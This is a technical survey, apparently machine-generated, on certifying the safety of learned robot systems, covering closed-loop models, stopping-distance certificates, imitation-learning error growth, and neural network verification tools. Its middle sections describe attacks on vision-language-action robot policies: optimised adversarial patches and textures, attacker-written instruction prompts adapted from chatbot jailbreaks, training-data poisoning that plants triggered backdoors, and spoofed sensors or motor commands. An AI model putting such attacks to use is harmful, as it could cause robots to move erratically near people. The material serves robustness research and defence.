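# Certifying the safety of learned robot systems from perception to actuation

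## What a safety certificate for a learned robot states

A learned robot has at least one step between sensing and movement that was trained on data rather than written by hand as rules. Usually that step is a neural network that interprets camera images, but in some recent robots a single network turns images into motor commands. A safety certificate for such a robot is a checkable argument that a stated safety property holds under stated assumptions, either with certainty or with a stated probability. For example, the property could be that a warehouse vehicle never touches a person, and the assumptions would limit the camera error, the braking delay and people's walking speed.

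Work on these certificates combines control theory, the study of machines that correct themselves by feedback, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification. It also uses statistics, because nobody can list in advance every image a camera will record.

### From sensor to motor

A robot's sensors include cameras, laser or radar rangefinders, and encoders that measure the angle of each joint. The state is the true condition of the robot and its surroundings, including their positions and speeds. A perception module, usually a neural network, computes an estimate of the state from the sensor readings. A planner works out a path from the estimate, a controller converts the path into commands, and motors and brakes carry them out. Cars have one more step before planning. In the classical arrangement that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, a prediction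 module forecasts the movements of other road users over several seconds. A policy is the whole rule, often a learned one, that turns observations or state estimates into actions.

A modular design has separate parts of this kind, with a state estimate between them. Engineers can debug or replace one module without touching the others. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's drawbacks. A perception module may score well on object detection in ways that hardly matter to the planner, and the planner may work from a delayed summary that omits some of the sensor data.

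The end-to-end design replaces the chain with one network. In robot arms, this network is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that maps camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly to robot actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, takes in camera images, joint positions and a prompt, and outputs short sequences of joint or gripper commands. Robots it controls fold laundry and operate an espresso machine, and the network never has to output the position of the cup. In cars, Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Wayve trains a single model for the entire driving task and that Tesla scrapped its modular code for an end-to-end network. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged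 that the modular code was much easier to debug, but found "codifying human values" in it too difficult.

Many systems lie somewhere between the two. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains its network end to end but also has it output explicit objects and road elements, so that software can check the result while the car drives (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, because it is hard to understand how a network that goes straight from pixels to steering reaches its decisions. Neither post reports how often that layer intervenes, so they are much weaker evidence of how well the design works than of what Waymo chose.

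For a certificate, the important difference between the designs is whether they produce a state estimate. An engineer can compare an estimate with the true state and give the error in metres, but a network that goes directly from image to action produces no estimate to compare.

### The closed loop in four equations

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the modular robot and its world as four equations:

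- Sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- Perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- Policy: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- Dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

Here t counts time steps. The true state s and the circumstances e, such as light or dust, determine the observation o. Perception turns o into the state estimate ŝ, and the policy turns ŝ into the action u. The function f represents the motors, the brakes and the physics, and gives the next state. That state goes back into the first equation, so the robot's action changes what it senses next. Engineers call this a closed loop. For an end-to-end policy, uₜ = π(oₜ) replaces the two middle equations.

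Safety depends on s, the true distance to the wall, but the robot computes with the estimate ŝ. Engineers can write down f for a simple vehicle, and Peper and colleagues assume that both f and π are known. Nobody has a formula for g, which would have to produce every pixel of every possible image, so Peper and colleagues treat g and h together as a black box and learn about it from samples.

The equations leave out timing. Most recent VLAs for robot arms output a chunk of several future actions at once, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). While the robot carries out a chunk, it is acting on an observation that is going out of date.

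### The parts of a certificate

A certificate consists of a property, a set of assumptions, a strength and a time span.

The property is a statement about the true state, for example that the distance to the wall stays above zero. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls it the safety specification. In its framework, a verifier checks the specification against a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings that contains most of the assumptions. Control theorists often use "certificate" more narrowly, for a single function of the state whose behaviour along every possible path proves the property. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) covers the two familiar kinds: Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system is stable, and barrier functions, which prove that it stays inside a given set.

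A safety proof guarantees nothing where its assumptions fail. Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to come close to a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barricade. They used data gathered under one level of sensor noise to prove a success probability of at least 0.58, and the vehicle succeeded in every new run under the same noise. They then kept the controller the same but added a constant offset to the estimates of the waypoint's position. The success rate fell to 50.5 percent, below the proved minimum, at an offset of 2.45 units, and to 2.5 percent at 3 units.

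The strength of a certificate is whether it guarantees a property in every case its assumptions allow or only with some minimum probability. A probabilistic certificate often needs two numbers. In the main theorem of Peper and colleagues, for example, a run satisfies the property with probability at least 1 − β, and this bound holds with confidence 1 − α. Here β limits the probability that a run violates the property, and α limits the probability that an unrepresentative data sample produced a wrong β.

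The certified probability also depends on the resolution of the proof. Peper and colleagues divided the vehicle's possible positions into square cells. When they reduced the side of each cell from 1.0 to 0.5 units, the proved minimum probability rose from 0.036 to 0.9998 for the same vehicle. A low certified probability can therefore result from either a dangerous robot or a coarse calculation.

The time span matters most when the guarantee is probabilistic. If a bound on perception error holds in 99 percent of camera frames and failures are independent, a camera that records 100 frames in ten seconds has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of at least one failure in that time. A guarantee that the bound holds throughout 99 percent of trips would be much stronger.

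### Safety, reliability and official approval

Safety, in the narrow sense, means that the robot never enters a forbidden state. Reliability means that it finishes its task. A robot that never leaves its charger can be safe without being reliable. Chou (2022), in *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control*, aims to guarantee both. He estimates how wrong the learned perception and dynamics models can be near their training data, uses that estimate to bound how far the robot can stray from its plan, and restricts the planner to plans that leave room for that deviation.

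"Safety" does not always mean the same thing. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the most important requirements of correct behaviour in general. The waypoint experiment counted both collisions and running out of time as failures, so its success rate of 50.5 percent does not show how many of the failed runs ended in a collision.

A mathematical certificate also differs from approval by a regulator or testing body. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes a robot-arm system that uses statistical bounds on a person's future position to formally check the arm's movements. Certification under the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 still requires a separate bound on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

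### A worked example: stopping before a wall

A robot drives at 2 m/s straight towards a wall. It can brake at 2 m/s², but its brakes take effect 0.1 s late. During the delay it covers 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), here 4/4 = 1 m. The robot therefore needs 1.2 m in total to stop.

The robot needs 1.2 m to stop, but its distance estimate may be wrong by up to 0.3 m. If it braked at an estimated 1.2 m, the true distance could be 0.9 m, and it would hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s. It must therefore brake at an estimated 1.5 m, which leaves at least 1.2 m. The 0.1 s delay has to include the wait for the next camera frame, since the robot may pass the 1.5 m mark between two frames.

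The complete certificate states that the robot never touches the wall (property), for certain (strength), during the whole approach (time span), provided that the assumptions hold. Each assumption covers a different part of the path from sensor to motor. The last column gives the speed at impact if only that assumption fails and everything else is at its worst permitted value.

| Assumption | What it covers | Example of a breach | Speed at impact |
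|---|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate within 0.3 m | Camera and perception module | Error of 0.5 m | 0.9 m/s |
| Delay of at most 0.1 s | Computer, policy and timing | Delay of 0.2 s | 0.9 m/s |
| Deceleration of at least 2 m/s² | Brakes, tyres and floor | 1.5 m/s² on a wet floor | 1.0 m/s |
| Speed of at most 2 m/s | Motor and speed control | 2.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

The certificate also depends on the wall standing still, an assumption that is easy to overlook because it doesn't concern any component. The robot takes 1.1 s to stop, and a person who walks towards it at 1 m/s covers 1.1 m in that time.

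The guarantee reduces the robot's performance. When the estimate is exact, the robot stops 0.3 m earlier than it had to. When the estimate is 0.3 m too short, the robot brakes at a true distance of 1.8 m and stops 0.6 m from the wall. Performance lost because a guarantee allows for more error than occurs is called conservatism. In a narrow corridor, it can keep a robot from doing its job.

### Why accuracy on a test set is not a certificate

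Suppose a policy chooses the right action on 99 percent of a test set. That figure is a good estimate of its accuracy on new cases if they are drawn independently from the same source as the test set. In a closed loop they are not, because later observations depend on earlier actions, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out. For example, when a small steering error brings a car closer to the kerb, the next image shows a view that is rare in the training data, and the policy is more likely to err again.

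*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how errors accumulate in a policy that copies an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert recorded, and the task lasts T steps. If errors did not affect later steps, the expected number of errors would be Tε. But a single error can take the robot to places the expert never visited, where every remaining step may go wrong, so the total can grow as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. Asking the expert what to do in the situations that the learner itself reaches brings the total back to the order of Tε.

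The worst case is more severe for continuous actions, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. The theorem concerns specially constructed hard cases and does not imply that every copied policy drifts off course. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and executing actions in chunks reduced it in simulation. Low test error alone does not show whether a given robot's errors will grow this way.

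A planner that closely matches recorded driving can still drive badly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven planners' average distance from an expert's recorded path with their driving scores in a simulator. The planner with the smallest distance, 0.73, had the second-worst driving score, 37.72 out of 100. Across the seven, the rank correlation was −0.36 and not statistically significant. Newer metrics, which still use recorded traffic but penalise collisions and leaving the road, predicted driving scores much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. These samples are small, and even a perfect correlation would only rank the planners, without bounding the chance that the best one crashes.

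Closed-loop testing removes the problem of feedback but still covers only the conditions tested. Kadam and Parsa report that two VLAs with success rates above 90 percent on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, fell to 0 percent when experimenters moved the objects slightly. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about cars. A million safe miles are evidence of a low failure rate only while traffic stays the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. A certificate can include trials if it states why their results should apply to future cases.

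Engineers try to supply such arguments in six ways. They can prove the whole control loop safe before deployment, bound the perception error and design control that tolerates it, or certify the robot's actions against bounded attacks. They can also derive guarantees from trials and calibration data, guard an uncertified policy at run time, or combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case that follows a standard. These approaches differ on whether one guarantee can cover both natural error and deliberate attack, whether guarantees for the parts combine into a guarantee for the robot, and whether any guarantee can cover policies that act directly from images.

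## The errors and attacks a guarantee must cover, from sensor to motor

The certificate for the robot in front of the wall needed one number each for distance error, delay, braking and speed. These numbers are hard to choose for a learned robot system because its errors depend on what the camera sees and can repeat from frame to frame, and an attacker may be causing them.

A natural error is one that nobody intends, such as glare, delay or a worn joint. An adversarial input is a sensor input or an object that someone has altered to make the robot err. Both can enter at any stage between sensor and motor.

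### Describing an error mathematically

The simplest description of sensor error is a bounded set: ‖õ − o‖ ≤ ε, where o is the correct sensor reading, õ is the reading the robot receives, and ‖·‖ measures the size of the difference. The guarantee must then hold for every reading within ε of the correct one. A probability distribution instead describes how often errors of each size occur, so the guarantee can ignore the rarest errors, but it holds only with a stated probability.

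For an attacker who can alter part of a scene, researchers usually specify a region of the image:

õ = (1 − M) ⊙ o + M ⊙ p

The mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and p can be any pattern. A threat model is the exact set of changes an analysis allows the attacker to make. A complete one also includes what the attacker knows about the robot.

A proof for one of these sets rarely carries over to another. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a bound of 8/255 lets every pixel change by about 3 percent of its range. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5 percent of the image but can change those pixels by their full range, so neither set contains the other.

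### Sensing

A camera's natural errors include noise, dead pixels, motion blur, glare and a shifted view after a knock to its mount. Robots also have to combine sensor readings taken at different times. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors report at different rates and with different delays. It adds that a robot reaching for an object may block its own camera's view of it, so the robot's actions cause some of its sensing errors.

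In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how such errors affect π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence. They applied 17 kinds of disturbance to the LIBERO tasks, some to the camera images and others to later stages. π0's success rate was 96.0 percent without disturbance and averaged 62.6 percent with it.

| What changed | Mean success | Least harmful kind | Most harmful kind |
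|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images (6 kinds) | 62.6% | Motion blur, 93.7% | Dead pixels, 20.8% |
| Surroundings (3 kinds) | 74.8% | Lighting, 94.3% | External force, 37.1% |
| Instruction (3 kinds) | 80.9% | Reordered sentence, 84.7% | Replaced words, 78.7% |
| Robot's actions (5 kinds) | 44.5% | Uniform noise, 63.5% | Constant bias, 23.0% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of the system. When they expressed noise as a share of the largest permitted value, action noise of 2.5 percent cut success to 52.4 percent, and 5 percent made the policy fail completely. But motors and cameras may not produce errors of the same relative size, so the ranking measures sensitivity more than risk. The averages also hide the cases that matter most for certification. If a guarantee covers dead pixels, good performance under blur can't make up for failures under dead pixels.

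An attacker can also feed a sensor false signals. A lidar, or laser rangefinder, calculates distance from the time a light pulse takes to return, so pulses from another source can create points where there is no object. Counterfeit satellite signals can shift the position that a GPS receiver computes. A common model assumes the attacker can set the readings of up to k sensors to any values. With three sensors measuring the same distance and k = 1, the middle reading equals one of the two unattacked readings or lies between them, so its error is no larger than the larger of their errors. This argument fails if one false signal reaches two sensors.

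### Perception

A neural network's errors are usually not independent from one camera frame to the next, because successive frames are nearly identical. A network that mistakes a kerb for a lane marking in one frame will probably do so again in the next. Control textbooks often assume instead that an estimate equals the true state plus independent noise with an average of zero, in which case averaging many readings removes most of the error.

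Suppose a car corrects a tenth of its estimated distance from the lane centre at each step:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ − 0.1 p̂ₜ

Here p is the true offset and p̂ is the estimate. If the errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, they largely cancel, and the car wanders around the centre with a standard deviation of about 0.07 m. If the estimate is always 0.3 m too high, the car settles 0.3 m from the centre. The error may also grow with the offset. If p̂ = −0.2p, for example, the estimate is on the wrong side of the centre, so the car steers further away. Its offset grows by 2 percent per step, which turns 0.1 m into 0.7 m after 100 steps.

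Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, therefore treat the sensor and network together as a fixed function of the state, which gives the same error whenever the robot returns to the same state. They estimate the true state x from the perceived state x̂ with the model

x = x̂ + r(x̂) + w

The function r is the systematic part of the error. The remainder w is random, but its spread also depends on x̂. If two very different states produce the same x̂, no correction can be right for both.

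They also tested controllers that treated x̂ as the true state. In three simulated systems, 58, 85 and 61 percent of ten-second runs left the safe set. The runs started where the system would have left the safe set within one second without control, so these figures overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. For the first two systems, the researchers made up the errors as sine and cosine functions of the state. The third used a trained lane detector in a driving simulator, so its 61 percent is better evidence about real networks.

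Unfamiliar scenes are harder to model because they involve distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which data were collected and those in which the robot works. An error distribution estimated under the old conditions may not hold under the new ones. There is also no obvious way to measure how unfamiliar a scene is. Adding irrelevant objects to the table reduced π0's performance by only three percentage points, but slightly moving the objects used in the task made the two VLAs that Kadam and Parsa describe fail every time.

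More training data helps a policy withstand disturbance, but with diminishing returns. In tests by Guo and colleagues on a real arm picking up a bowl, doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 raised π0's success rate under disturbance from 37.5 to 60.0 percent, and doubling them again added only five points. Without disturbance, the policy succeeded every time at all three data sizes.

### Patches and altered objects

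An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker optimises to disrupt a network and then places in the camera's view. The camera records the patch correctly, and the error arises in the network.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, used adversarial patches to attack OpenVLA, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. They ran 500 trials in each of LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks. OpenVLA failed in 23.5 percent of trials without a patch and in 28.3 percent with a patch of random noise. With the most effective optimised patches, it failed in every trial, even in suites that the researchers had not used to make the patch. They reported an attack success rate of over 43 percent in 100 trials on a real UR10e arm.

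The gap between 28.3 and 100 percent shows why a probability distribution describes an attacker poorly. An attacker deliberately picks the harmful pattern, which a randomly drawn patch will almost never have. It is therefore disputed whether one guarantee can cover both natural error and attack.

In the 2024 study, the attacker could use recordings of whole tasks to optimise the patch. A different team, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), assumed in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that the attacker sees only the first K camera frames of a task that may last 220 to 520 steps. The attacker can query the model and use some of its internal signals, but can only add one fixed patch of limited size to the scene. OpenVLA failed in an average of 58.7 percent of simulated trials when K was 10 and 81.0 percent when K was 30. Compressing or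 blurring the images before the model received them lowered the failure rate for K = 30 by less than two percentage points.

Every failed trial counts as a successful attack in these percentages, including trials that would have failed anyway. The percentages are also hard to compare with the 2024 results. One of the older attacks scored 12.0 percent on the longest tasks in the 2026 study, but in the 2024 study OpenVLA failed 46.3 percent of those tasks without any attack.

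The 2026 team's physical experiment is easier to interpret because it includes a baseline. They mounted an 18 cm square print in view of a real arm's camera and ran 50 trials of each task with and without it. Success fell from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on the other. They did not report trials with a harmless print of the same size, so part of the drop might have come from having any print in view.

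An attacker may not need access to the robot's own model. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a 25 cm patch against one policy, FastWAM, and tried it on others in simulation. FastWAM's average success fell from 95.5 to 35.3 percent. LaWAM's fell from 99.0 to 41.8 percent, although it had not been used to make the patch. A random patch of the same size reduced FastWAM's success to 62.3 percent but LaWAM's only to 92.3, so covering part of the table explains much of FastWAM's loss but little of LaWAM's. Placing the same patch under a different object also let the attacker choose which object the robot would mishandle.

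*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker change an object's surface colours but not its shape. The altered surface moves and turns with the object, so it covers different pixels in each frame rather than a fixed region of the image. The attack stays effective from many viewpoints, and the paper reports failure rates of up to 96.7 percent. A proof that allows for a small altered square anywhere in the image would not cover an altered object that appears larger than the square.

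All these experiments count an unfinished task as a failure, so the failure rates do not measure how often an arm hit something. Wang and colleagues (2024) saw the real arm move erratically, which they considered a risk to people nearby.

### Planning and policy

A policy can act too late even with a correct view of the scene. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo et al., 2026) describes OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time and carries out 20 per second. Even if computation is instantaneous, the eighth action begins 0.35 s after the first, and a hand moving at 1 m/s covers 35 cm in that time. The usual model of delay is uₜ = π(oₜ₋d), where d can take any value up to a maximum D. This model fails when an overloaded computer, or an attacker who floods the network with traffic, pushes the delay past D.

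Instructions have no natural measure of distance, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers therefore tend to list the changes they allow, such as synonyms or a different word order. In tests by Guo and colleagues, deliberately ambiguous or distracting prompts reduced π0's success rate to 79.2 percent, about the same as innocent rewording did. Special training raised the success rate on reworded prompts from 78.7 to 91.3 percent, but the rate on ambiguous or distracting prompts rose only to 80.2 percent.

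Some attackers write their own instructions instead of distorting someone else's. Wang and colleagues (2026) mention earlier work in which text prompts, adapted from attacks on chatbots, made robots carry out actions the attacker chose. Such a prompt has no correct version to compare it with, so a bound on the change in wording is useless. The guarantee has to limit what the robot does under any instruction.

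An attacker can also poison the training data by altering some of the examples from which the policy learns. Under a common threat model, the attacker can alter up to m examples. This can create a backdoor, where the policy behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a certain object in view. Accuracy on a test set without the trigger will be normal, and statistical guarantees calculated from that test set will also miss the backdoor. A proof about the trained network, however, would cover every trigger inside the set of inputs it checks.

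### Actuation

The standard model of an actuation error adds a bounded disturbance δ to the command u, so that the robot carries out u + δ. This describes small inaccuracies well, but a broken joint changes the dynamics f themselves. If a joint locks, it carries out none of its commanded movements, so its error is always δ = −u. A bound on δ would then have to be as large as the largest command.

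Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, simulated joint faults on a seven-joint arm controlled by π0.5, the successor to π0. The π0.5 policy completed 96.6 percent of LIBERO tasks with all joints working and an average of 48.4 percent with one joint locked. Its success rate depended heavily on which joint was locked, at 0 percent for the second joint and 86.9 percent for the sixth.

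Some of these failures were unavoidable because the arm could no longer reach the object. Added friction is a fairer test of the policy, since a stiff joint can still reach every position. When the researchers raised one joint's friction setting from 1 to 150, average success was 61.4 percent.

They also tested a version of π0.5 trained with the method of Guo and colleagues, which prepares a policy for noisy actions. It did slightly worse than the ordinary version, scoring 47.5 percent with locked joints and 59.4 percent with friction. Robustness to disturbed commands therefore did not transfer to a damaged body. On a real arm of another type, π0.5 failed every trial of a bowl-moving task when either of two joints was locked. The researchers tested only this task on the real arm, and they avoided locking other joints partly to protect the hardware.

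Attackers can reach this stage through the robot's software. Wang and colleagues (2026) cite known weaknesses in the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework. If an attacker can replace the motor commands, a worst-case analysis must allow for any command the motors can execute. Proofs about perception or the policy then give no protection, and safety depends on limits built into the hardware.

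### Errors that outlast their cause

The cause of a failure may be unclear by the time the failure is visible. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have been late. An error can also do damage after it has stopped, because the robot has to continue from wherever the error left it.

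Wu and colleagues measured this effect in simulation. They let a patch disturb OpenVLA-OFT for five groups of actions, or two seconds, then restored clean images and let the policy finish within the remaining steps. On the longest tasks, it succeeded in 36.2 percent of cases, compared with 95.7 percent after a random patch and 100 percent with no patch.

To test whether the size of the action errors explained the difference, the researchers added random errors of the same size to the robot's actions. The policy then recovered in 89.9 percent of cases, and in 87.0 percent when the random errors all pointed the same way. A bound on an error's size therefore does not determine its typical effect. A guarantee that holds for every error within the bound would still cover the attack, but one based on the average effect of random errors would not.

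Successive errors under attack were also far from independent. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.813, compared with 0.370 under a random patch. The 63 percent chance of at least one perception failure in 100 frames, calculated earlier, assumed independence. Correlated errors can make a failure-free trip more likely, but they can also make failures last for more consecutive frames when they occur.

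The experiment used one family of patches, inserted digitally at a fixed place in the image. All the failures came from running out of steps, and no object left the workspace. But Jo and colleagues found a similar pattern with natural faults. The longer they left a joint locked before releasing it, the less often the policy completed the task afterwards. A certificate must therefore limit both how long an error lasts and how far the robot can move from its intended path in that time.

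The table lists common models for each stage. Many guarantees combine several of them.

| Stage | Error or attack | Usual model | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Noise, blur, dead pixels | Small change to every pixel, or independent random noise | Large changes to a few pixels; damage that persists |
| Sensing | Glare and occlusion | List of test conditions | Occlusion that the robot's own movement causes |
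| Sensing | False lidar or positioning signals | Any readings from at most k sensors | One signal that reaches more than k sensors |
| Perception | Wrong position estimate | Independent noise with an average of zero | Bias, and errors that depend on the state |
| Perception | Unfamiliar scene | Same distribution as the collected data | Distribution shift |
| Perception | Patch | Any pattern within a region of the image | Larger patches and altered objects |
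| Perception | Altered texture | Any colours on an object of fixed shape | Changes of shape |
| Policy | Delay | At most D steps | Overload, or an attack on the network |
| Policy | Misleading instruction | List of permitted rewordings | New instructions from the attacker |
| Policy | Poisoned training data | At most m altered examples | Tampering with the finished network |
| Actuation | Inaccurate movement | Bounded addition to the command | Errors that grow with the command |
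| Actuation | Locked or stiff joint | List of altered dynamics | Unlisted faults and combinations of faults |
| Actuation | False motor commands | Any command the motors can execute | Damage to the brakes or hardware limits |

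## Proving the whole control loop safe before deployment

Even when noise, delay and tampering are limited, infinitely many different errors are usually possible. Formal verification aims to prove before deployment that the robot stays safe under all of them. Formal verification researchers argue that no amount of testing can replace such a proof. If one run in a million ends in a crash, 10,000 random test runs have only about a 1 percent chance of including a crash. The chance can be even smaller when the crash requires a particular sequence of errors.

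Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compared proof with testing on a simulated rover that steers around obstacles using an inexact estimate of its position. From each starting state on a grid, they ran 10,000 simulations with random estimation errors. The simulations missed many starting states from which the worst sequence of errors leads to a collision. A tester might still have thought the runs were sufficient, because the results settled after a tenth of them. The proof method found the missed states and produced error sequences that cause collisions.

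### Bounding the output of one network

A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample (an input that violates it). It calculates with the whole set at once instead of with single inputs.

Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂
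- z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are sensor readings between −1 and 1, and y is a motor command that must not exceed 3.5.

The simplest method carries an interval through each layer. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so after ReLU both values lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is too loose to prove the limit of 3.5. No input produces 4, because the first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1. The interval method does not track that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

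CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps that information by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the upper lines of the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, and the result proves the limit of 3.5.

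The true maximum is 2, so y would satisfy a limit of 2.5, but proving it would require a tighter bound. A verifier can get one by splitting the problem according to the signs of z₁ and z₂. In the four cases, y is exactly 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0, none of which exceeds 2. But n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases, so practical verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

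### How large a network a verifier can handle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 verifiers performed under time limits on cloud computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN with branch and bound and adjusts the slopes α to tighten its bounds. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

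The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved 61.5 percent of the problems for two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, where every pixel could change by 1/255 of its range. The leading tools solved 99 percent of a set of problems about indoor robot cameras, but the permitted camera movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The robot policy π0.7 is about 36 times as large as the biggest network in the competition.

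Verifiers can also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but that benchmark would hardly expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs, because its designers had removed problems with easily found counterexamples. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

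### From one decision to a reachable set

Verifiers calculate reachable sets because a bound on one motor command does not show where the robot will be ten seconds later. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system could be in, from any allowed starting state and under any allowed disturbance. If none of the reachable sets over a period contains a forbidden state, the robot is safe for that whole period.

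Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to calculate, so verifiers use larger sets that are certain to contain them. This over-approximation keeps the proof valid, but the excess can grow at each step. Suppose a vehicle halves its offset p from the lane centre at every step:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + uₜ, with uₜ = −0.5pₜ

If the offset p starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. A verifier that first bounds the command u computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5. If it then adds the intervals for p and u, it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next offset. After ten steps, its interval reaches 58 in each direction, while the true offset is at most 0.001. This calculation cannot prove the controller safe, even though the controller works very well.

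The interval grows because the calculation ignores the link between the command and the state that produced it. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this one-step error. They also describe multi-step error, which arises when a verifier divides the state space into cells and counts a whole cell as reachable if the reachable set touches any part of it.

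A verifier can stop the excess from accumulating by proving that a set of states is invariant, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step, the system stays there indefinitely, so the verifier has to check only one step. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables. The three best tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

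Those controllers, like the ones in much work on closed loops, receive the state directly instead of an image. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the main competition category for closed-loop systems, which is part of the annual ARCH-COMP. In this category, neural networks control machines whose motion follows differential equations. The networks used in 2023 generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers, according to Cai and colleagues. Most conventional tools for the task did not support convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images.

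### A generative network in place of the camera

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) that camera images make verification difficult, because a verifier needs a set of inputs to check and there is no formula for the images. For example, the set of all images that show a car five metres ahead depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. A set containing every possible combination of pixels would be mostly meaningless noise.

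In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network. They worked on TaxiNet, a benchmark in which a light aircraft with a camera on its wing taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset p and heading error θ from each image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. This network reads grey images, shrunk from flight simulator pictures to only 8 by 16 pixels.

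They trained the camera model as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate images that a second network, trained at the same time, can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers for variations such as the position of the dashes on the centreline. Connecting its output to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

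The verification then has three steps:

1. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image can cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next, and repeat.

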